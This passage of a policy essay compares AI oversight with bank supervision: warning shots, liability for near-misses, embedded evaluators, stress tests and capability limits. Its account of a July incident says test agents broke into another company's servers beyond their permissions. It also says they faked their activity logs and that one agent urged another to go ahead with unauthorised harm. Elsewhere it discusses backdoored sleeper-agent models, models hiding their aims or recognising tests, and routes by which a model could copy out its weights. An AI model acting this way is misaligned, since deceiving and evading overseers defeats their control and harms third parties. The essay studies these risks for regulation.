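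OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and used more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The law had not required OpenAI to report any of this. A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", and SB 53 didn't cover several later disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta either. Nobody had died or been injured, so the only plausible ground for requiring a report was the rule on deception. That rule arguably applied, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deceit. But if the state's reading is right, its formal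 count of critical incidents omits the best-documented near-miss of the year. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), says California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, since the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy.

### The dispute over warning shots

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a common name for an AI accident or near-miss that alerts people to a greater danger. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that many researchers think governments will accept strict and costly rules only after such events. The response to the attack gives this view some support. OpenAI's leaders had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but two years later the company was asking for tougher rules.

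Warning shots may be more useful to engineers than to politicians. Before July, engineers could only guess how a large group of agents might escape a test, but now they have the logs. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board during the attack. So one cause was that the models kept trying ever riskier methods when they had no acceptable way to give up, which developers can fix. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

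But people can ignore a warning, as they did at Davis-Besse and as OpenAI did when it missed the signs in May. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to face its implications. Others doubted OpenAI's motives. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the company's announcement was publicity first and an admission of fault second. A company that wants to look both powerful and responsible may gain from disclosing an impressive failure, but it can more easily keep quiet about a dull failure that shows carelessness.

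A warning may also fail to produce agreement even when everyone believes it. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay to stay below a disastrous climate threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. The July attack showed that a threshold might exist, but not how close it was.

A more basic worry is that the failures people see may be unlike the one nobody would survive. Suppose developers have two models with harmful aims. One acts on them clumsily, and the other behaves well whenever it might be observed. Only the first will cause a warning shot. If developers then retrain it until their monitors find nothing, they may have removed the harmful aims or merely taught the model to hide them, and the monitoring results would look the same either way. The July agents were easy to study afterwards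 because they left messages and wrote down their reasoning. The incident is therefore good evidence about agents that cheat openly, but much weaker evidence about a system that conceals its intentions.

Near-misses are still worth learning from, but this is a reason to act without waiting for one, especially as the warning might never come.

### Making companies pay for near-misses

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using near-misses to put a price on disasters that no court could deal with afterwards. Suppose releasing an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the expected harm is $80 billion. The developer has little financial reason to consider that harm, because it would never have to pay for it.

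Weil proposes charging for the risk when the harm was small enough to compensate but the same conduct could easily have led to something far worse. In one of his examples, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover the illness. Weil would add punitive damages for the much greater risk the company took by deploying a system with such tendencies. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but he would drop that condition in these cases.

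The size of the award depends on how often such a risk ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten releases like this one leads to a case over a near-miss, the award has to be $800 billion for the developer's expected payment to be $80 billion. The developer would pay while everyone was still alive, so the scheme has the advantage over a capital reserve that it does not need anyone to survive a terminal failure.

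But the court needs to know the chance of extinction, which nobody has observed. An expert who puts the chance at one in ten million would cut the award to $80 billion, and another who puts it at one in 100,000 would raise the award to $8 trillion. Weil can reply that the present price of the risk is zero, which is certainly wrong if the risk is real, but a jury would still have little basis for choosing between those figures.

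American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. If the volunteers' illnesses cost $10 million, that suggests a limit of around $90 million, thousands of times less than the $800 billion award in the example. Few companies could pay that award anyway. Weil therefore wants developers to carry liability insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to check their safety. But an insurer would also need enough money to pay, and it would have the same trouble estimating the risk.

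Large penalties might also reduce what people learn. A company that expects to pay billions for admitting a near-miss has a strong reason to hide it, which is why the aviation regulator limits penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. A large discount for prompt and complete reports could weaken the incentive to hide near-misses, but it would also weaken the deterrent. Many near-misses injure nobody, so nobody can sue over them. Weil's idea works best for making developers more careful about failures that have victims, and it can't replace a duty to report the rest.

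### Starting small and adopting slowly

Smaller failures, unlike near-misses, do damage, but a society can limit that damage by choosing where it first uses a technology. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many industries can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one that may be dangerous. If a disaster reveals the danger, only some industries can switch back.

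Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual. Industries where a disaster would do less harm should generally adopt first, and the pace should usually increase as time passes without a disaster. Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but generally can't fix this, because the right pace differs between, say, advertising and the power grid.

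The case for waiting comes from what society learns in the meantime. Suppose people start with a 20% belief that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would reveal itself at an average rate of 10% a year. After t quiet years, the belief should be:

Belief = 0.2 × e^(−0.1t) / (0.2 × e^(−0.1t) + 0.8)

The estimated probability of danger falls from 20% to 8.4% after ten years without any sign of it, and to 3.3% after twenty. If the danger would become visible at a rate of only 0.1% a year, ten such years would lower the estimate only to 19.8%, and society would have given up ten years of benefits while learning almost nothing.

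People learn nothing by waiting if a dangerous technology and a safe one would look the same throughout the wait. This could happen if the danger appears only when people use the technology widely, or only in systems more capable than any that exist so far, or if a system conceals the danger. In these cases a delay is worthwhile only if researchers use the time to find out something that waiting alone would not reveal.

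In the model, society also survives the disaster, learns from it that the technology is dangerous, and switches back wherever it can. If the disaster were terminal, years without a disaster would still be reassuring, but society would learn of the danger too late to act. People adopting the technology slowly would then have to rely on smaller accidents or research for warnings. Starting with low-risk industries helps only if an accident stays in the industry where it began, but July's attack spread from one company's internal test to another company's servers.

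### Simulating failures

Researchers can also create a dangerous system on purpose, in a form too weak to do much harm. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when told that it was 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training, and one training method made some models better at recognising their trigger. The experiment showed, without anyone suffering an attack, that standard safety training can leave a hidden fault in place.

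The experiment is useful because it tests one of the safeguards in the precursor calculation, developers' ability to remove such a fault if it is present. It does not show how likely the fault is to arise by accident, because the researchers put it there.

People can rehearse their own decisions as well. Mengesha thinks learning by doing may be undesirable or impossible for AI, because the potential harm is growing and the time to respond is shrinking. He proposes a public registry of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then does nothing obvious. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then find gaps, such as two companies each relying on the other to act first.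 Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to follow their plan.

Filing a plan does not guarantee that it will be used. Switzerland had prepared a bail-in of Credit Suisse but set it aside. The scenarios would also cover only dangers that somebody had imagined. But drills can expose ordinary failures unrelated to the scenario. A drill at OpenAI in June might have revealed that what one team knew about the message board would not reach the people in charge of security.

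Realism is a problem for every simulation. If a test is too artificial, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently in real use. Making the test more realistic usually means giving the model more tools and a harder task, and then the test itself can cause harm, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, which began as a simulated attack.

### Asking someone who knows

Knowledge held by others can replace experience altogether. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner with a mentor who knows the answer can ask once instead of guessing, and so loses nothing.

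Plaut and colleagues prove a much more general version. Their learner never gets to start again, may face infinitely many situations, and doesn't know at first which actions are fatal. It follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations. When a situation is too unlike those it has seen, it asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer in similar situations later. Even though some errors are permanent, the average gap between the learner's score and the mentor's shrinks towards zero over a long enough period, and so does the share of turns on which the learner needs help.

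The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The mentor is always available and answers before the learner acts.
- The learner can measure how similar two situations are, and what is right in one is usually right in others close to it.
- The mentor is good enough to copy, because the guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor walks into Hell, the learner may follow.

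The learning can also be extremely slow. The theoretical limit on the average gap shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of turns and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe how situations differ. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many turns with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. A real learner might do much better than this worst case, but the world has far more than ten relevant dimensions.

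Society has mentors for many AI risks. Security engineers know a lot about isolating software, and a company that has had an accident can advise others, which is the best argument for sharing incident reports. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could also mentor a developer's staff. For a terminal failure, a mentor would need to know which steps are fatal without having seen anyone take them. Physicists in 1945 had a theory good enough to rule out igniting the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a far more capable system would do, and Yudkowsky and Narayanan would give a government nearly opposite advice.

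The learner also has to ask the right mentor. During the July attack, one agent recognised in its written reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's real systems, and it paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

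## Oversight that acts before a failure

The agent that paused during July's attack would have acted more safely by asking someone outside the project who had the power to say no. Bank supervisors have that power over banks, and regulators also use stress tests, approval requirements and preset limits. These all work before a failure, so none of them requires anyone to survive one. But officials have usually learned what to look for from earlier failures.

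### Why banks have supervisors as well as rules

Daniel Tarullo, who led bank regulation at the Federal Reserve after the 2008 crisis, points out that regulators can't measure a bank's risk of failure the way they can measure a factory's pollution, so they couldn't enforce a rule that banks must keep this risk below 1%. Instead, they set limits on things they can observe, such as capital, and banks look for ways to meet the limit while taking more risk. The first Basel rules, for example, required capital for a credit line (a promise to lend on request) only if it lasted more than a year. Banks soon arranged many credit lines to last just under a year. The public couldn't see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and reported it. In Tarullo's view, the distinctive job of supervisors today is to spot banks that obey a rule while defeating its purpose.

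Supervisors also need remedies they are willing to use. In the nineteenth century the federal supervisor could close a national bank that broke the law, but closing it would have cut off credit to local businesses, so the supervisor often let violations pass. In 1966 Congress let regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices and gave regulators the power to remove the officials responsible. In 1978 it added fines. Supervisors now rate each bank from 1 to 5, usually once a year. A bank with a bad rating pays higher insurance premiums and needs permission to change its senior managers. An AI regulator whose only power was to shut a company down might hesitate to use it, as those early supervisors did.

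Tarullo reads the research as showing that supervision has, on the whole, made banks safer. One study he cites, by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, examines what happened after the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four other southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its staff left rather than move, and for a while it examined lenders much less often. Lenders in those states then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures were more costly.

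### Supervisors for AI companies

Peter Wills wants governments to supervise frontier developers in a similar way. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its work and test results, and supervisors could ask for more documents or sit in on meetings. At first, supervisors might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

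His main reason is that many of the worst risks are still speculative and the technology changes quickly, so detailed rules written now could soon be out of date. Supervisors can start watching before anyone knows exactly what the rules should be, and they would also see models that a company uses internally but has not announced. Supervision therefore depends less on past failures than a capital requirement does. A supervisor doesn't need a record of disasters to notice that a company has skipped a safety test it promised to run. It is harder to know whether that was the right test, because nobody has seen the failure it is meant to prevent.

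Wills acknowledges that supervisors with this much discretion may be arbitrary, that companies may not know what supervisors want, and that the supervisors' files would attract hackers. Supervisors may also become too deferential to an industry that understands the technology better and can offer them far higher salaries. He thinks careful design can keep these problems manageable.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

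AI companies have begun a voluntary version of this. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for working inside the company. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its public release, but a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which outsiders can't see. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, says that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

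Six people from METR began work at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Instead, it shows the evidence to outsiders who publish their conclusions. The six have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators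 should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

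| | Bank supervisors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of their access | Law | Anthropic's commitment | Agreements with OpenAI |
| Extent of access | Any records they need | Comparable to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Duration | Permanent | Continuing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Findings mostly confidential | Free to publish, with some redactions | Free to publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
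| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |

Bank supervisors can force a bank to change, though they usually have to keep their findings confidential. AI evaluators such as METR can publish what they find but have no power to make a company act on it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR works in a building that also hosts staff of AI companies, it has disclosed social ties to them, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Gyges is right that this is a long way from bank supervision. But the right to publish has some force, because a company that threw its evaluators out after a bad report would alarm customers and legislators. Publishing helps only if the evaluators find the problem and report it while the company can still fix it.

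Under the arrangement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is a useful safeguard because readers might otherwise take a clean report as reassurance about things the assessors were not allowed to examine.

### Stress tests and their blind spots

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a bad period. Suppose that in a severe recession the bank with £74 million of capital and £1,000 million of loans loses £50 million on its loans and earns £10 million from its other business. It would have £34 million left. If the regulator requires at least £45 million, the bank has to raise another £11 million now, while investors are still willing to provide it.

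In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest American banking groups this way, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The tests then became regular. But the scenario chosen is usually a worse version of a recession that people remember. In the Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates were low or falling, as they had been in recent recessions. Silicon Valley Bank's trouble came from rising rates, so those scenarios would have missed it even if the bank had been large enough to be tested.

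Banks also adapt to tests they can predict. Tarullo notes that in late 2024, under pressure from large banks, the Federal Reserve said it would put its scenarios out for public comment, which would give the banks an early look. An AI model may itself recognise a test and adapt to it.

Red-teaming, the AI counterpart of a stress test, is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave under difficult conditions. Nagaraj and Lee warn against testing only the most extreme attack. In their simulations, the attack that mattered most was a moderate one that combined several methods, because it required few resources from the attacker and did damage in several ways at once.

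A reverse stress test depends less on history. Analysts might assume that a model has copied its own weights to a computer outside the company, and ask how it could have happened. The model would have needed access to the weights, a connection to the outside and enough time before anyone noticed. From each answer, analysts can identify something to remove or check without knowing how likely the whole sequence is. Nagaraj and Lee think the method is even more valuable for AI agents than for banks. However, analysts can only trace the routes they think of. They also have to describe the failure precisely, which is easy for stolen weights but harder for a gradual loss of control.

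### Approval before an activity starts

A company can't open a bank in the United States without a charter, and an existing bank needs permission to merge with another. Tarullo explains that merger approvals give supervisors unusual leverage, because a bank in a hurry to complete a deal may quickly fix problems it has ignored for years. But regulators have to use that leverage. In June 2021 the Federal Reserve approved Silicon Valley Bank's purchase of another bank, Boston Private. Five months later, supervisors sent Silicon Valley Bank the six findings about how it managed its cash.

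The best-known approval system, the one for medicines, shows how a regulator can prevent a disaster without having seen one like it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer had to show that it was safe and had not done so. She didn't know that it caused severe birth defects, which doctors in other countries recognised about a year later. But the agency got its power over new drugs from a law that Congress passed in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people.

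An AI regulator could use the same rule, so that doubt would delay a model instead of letting it through. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the drug agency, and Carson Ezell explain why a simple copy might not work. Developers and customers keep changing what an AI model can do after approval by retraining it or connecting it to new tools, whereas a pill stays the same. Many companies may be responsible for the final product, and its risks can spread to people who never use it. Nobody knows enough about the possible harms to say what test would be sufficient. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

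The timing of approval also matters. A regulator that approves models only for public release would not have stopped the July attack, which came from an internal test. Wills's threshold would apply earlier, before a large training run begins. With no finished model to examine, the regulator would have to judge the company's plans and its record with smaller models. Drug regulators can, as a last resort, withdraw an approved product after discovering a rare side effect, but withdrawing a model after a terminal failure would be too late.

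### Limits that trigger restrictions

After hundreds of savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s, Congress decided that regulators had waited too long to act. In 1991 it passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action", under which a bank faces tighter restrictions as its capital falls. This is a simplified version that uses capital as a share of total assets:

| Capital | What happens |
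|---|---|
| 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| 3% to 4% | It must limit its growth and file a plan to rebuild its capital |
| Below 3% | Regulators must take stronger steps, such as making it sell new shares or replace managers |
| 2% or less | Regulators normally close it within 90 days |

The law leaves regulators less room to hesitate, but it didn't prevent the hesitation that delayed action at Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's official capital ratio stayed well above every limit. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that every bank that had gone through these steps since 2008 and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to their size, those banks cost about as much as failed banks that had not gone through the steps. Capital usually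 falls only after a bank has made its bad loans, so a limit based on capital often triggers too late.

An AI version would need a measure that gives earlier warning. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A perplexity of 8 means the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

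Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Companies could then build much more capable agents without passing the limit, just as banks kept lending through credit lines of just under a year. That is a good reason to use several measures, but not to give up on limits. OpenAI's proposal has an advantage over the banking version because a capability limit would apply before the model did any damage, with no past disaster needed to trigger it. Someone would still have to decide where the limits go and what counts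 as an adequate safeguard.

### Mehta's three measures

Mehta proposes a more detailed system for models that companies use internally. It sets a threshold for each of three measures, and a company that misses a threshold faces extra restrictions, called "safety buffers". These limit what the company may do with a model until it has tested the model better or made it safer. The term recalls bank capital, but the buffers don't absorb losses.

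Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

Compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Mehta's example is an imaginary research agent, Model X, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, and multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses those higher figures, so a company that withholds information gets a stricter score. Model X's score rises to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the top risk tier.

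Cumulative red-team hours count the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less credit for testers who depend on the company or have limited access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
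| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires at least 1,000, so Model X needs more testing. The alignment robustness score measures how consistently a model follows its safety rules under attack and in unfamiliar situations. Model X scores 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.75 minimum, because it becomes less reliable during long tasks.

The company would then have to cut most of the agent's outgoing network connections and stop it from writing to the system that prepares the company's software for release. The company couldn't give the agent more users or tools, and it would have to arrange an independent evaluation. All the thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta expects a pilot to set the real ones. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising quickly and relax when progress slowed, much as regulators can ask banks for more capital during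 a lending boom.

Some of these numbers would be easy to game. Model X is 412 counted hours short. The company could cover the shortfall with 1,373 more hours from its own team, less than a year's work for one person, without admitting another outside tester. Requiring at least half the counted hours to come from independent testers would prevent this. The autonomy score has a different problem, because it is relative. If a rival launched an agent twice as autonomous, Model X's score would halve, its compute-at-risk would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the top tier without becoming any safer. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to keep such models in the top tier.

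Reach is also hard to score. The agents in the July attack were supposed to be cut off from the internet, so a score based on their permissions would have been close to zero. Mehta anticipates part of this problem and sets a minimum reach score for very capable models.

Mehta also draws on how banks have gamed capital rules. Banks that use their own models to calculate risk tend to choose favourable assumptions, so the latest Basel rules don't let the result fall below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. Mehta wants standard scoring tables for AI too. Companies would publish both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors would be able to check them.

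Mehta sets out limits to the comparison with banking. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet because it has to add up, but nothing similar exists for AI capability. Investors constantly reprice a bank's risk by trading its shares and bonds, while no market prices the danger of an AI model. AI capabilities can also change within weeks, which leaves regulators little time to think.

Mehta considers the objection that the system could give false assurance because its precise-looking ratios rest on layers of guesswork. Mehta replies that the measures are a starting point, to be tested and corrected in exercises such as a simulated theft of a model. But those exercises would mainly measure how fast people respond, and could not establish that a model with a low compute-at-risk score is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions are easier to defend than the scores, because cutting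 an undertested agent's connections reduces what it can do even if the number that triggered the cut was badly wrong.

### What transfers from banks' checks on their own models

Banks also have to check the mathematical models they use, for example to decide who gets a loan. Nagaraj and Lee compare these checks with what AI agents need:

| In a bank | For AI agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
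| A list of all models in use | A register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Separate teams to build, check and audit | The same | Yes |
| Experts who challenge the model | Independent red-teaming | Partly, because attackers adapt |
| Continuous monitoring | Logs, and a new review whenever the underlying model changes | Partly, because agents may behave differently when tested |
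| Spreading risk across many borrowers | Using many agents | No, if they share one underlying model |
| Capital | Limits on what agents can do | No |

AI oversight can copy most of how bank regulation is organised, but not most of its calculations. The register ranks agents by autonomy because risk builds up between human checks. If each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 1% after ten steps and 63% after 1,000.

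Nagaraj and Lee also keep the principle from American bank guidance that people who challenge a model need the skill to find its flaws, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get something done about them. Embedded evaluators have the skill. Their influence is the weakest of the three, because they can't delay a release.

None of these practices requires a past catastrophe, but Nagaraj and Lee admit that they can't yet estimate the probabilities involved. The records are sparse, and attackers try to make them misleading.

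### A public regulator or an industry one

Wills's supervisors would be public servants. Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's oversight. Google has adopted the idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly helped develop a version of it.

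American developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join the industry body. Independent members would outnumber industry representatives on its board by two or three. The body would write safety tests that models had to pass before use, including use inside the company that developed them. A government supervisor would approve the body's rules and could write its own if they were inadequate.

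Thomas's strongest argument is that an industry body could pay for good AI engineers, who cost about $1 million a year, with a levy on companies that sell computing power. Congress doesn't let government agencies pay that much. Thomas also expects the body's members to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That is plausible when one company is breaking a rule, but much less so when they all share a weakness. If every developer trains its models in the same unsafe way, none of them gains from pointing it out.

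The history of finance doesn't clearly favour private or public regulators. FINRA, a private regulator, found in 2009 that it had received repeated warnings about Allen Stanford years before his roughly $7 billion fraud collapsed. But staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the public agency that oversees FINRA, had suspected him since 1997. A public regulator can also misuse its position. Mehta worries that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour, and wants the regulator's powers to expire unless legislators renew them. That would limit abuse, but Coffee objects to expiring bank laws because only the industry is still watching when they come up for renewal, and his objection applies here too.

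Congress has not chosen between these kinds of oversight, and none of the main proposals was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Both bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would resemble bank supervisors more than METR's staff do, because a company couldn't ask them to leave.

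### How often supervision fails

Tarullo argues that bank supervision is prone to serious failures from time to time, even under leaders who believe in it. That should worry anyone who wants to copy it. His main example, Silicon Valley Bank, had quadrupled in size within a few years and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. When its own models showed too much risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and supervisors still didn't respond firmly.

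Tarullo gives several reasons. In good times, hardly anyone wants banks to lend less. When regulators proposed guidance in January 2006 on risky lending for commercial property, members of both parties in Congress complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. Supervisors are also short of staff. The assets of the five largest banking groups grew from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, while the number of examiners at one of the main federal agencies grew by about 27%. And if senior officials try to control examiners with detailed procedures, examiners may stop using the judgement that makes them useful. Tarullo suspects that AI tools may eventually be the best remedy.

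He acknowledges that outsiders mostly see supervision when it has failed, because its records are confidential and nobody writes a report about a bank that didn't collapse. The true record is probably better than the famous cases suggest. But all the pressures he describes would apply to AI, where the companies are richer, the technology changes faster and the public is eager for new products.

Imperfect supervision could still be very valuable. If supervisors prevented nine out of ten terminal failures among the five imaginary developers, the combined risk of such a failure over 30 years would fall from 13.9% to about 1.5%. In banking that would be an excellent result, because deposit insurance and resolution deal with the failures that get through. No such measures could deal with a terminal failure, so a 1.5% chance of losing everything would remain.

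A second check that catches nine in ten failures would cut the risk from about 1.5% to about 0.15%, but only if it works as well on the failures that the first check misses. A model that deceives the supervisors may well pass an approval test too, which would leave the risk near 1.5%. A safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting the deception, such as never giving the model access to its own weights, helps more.
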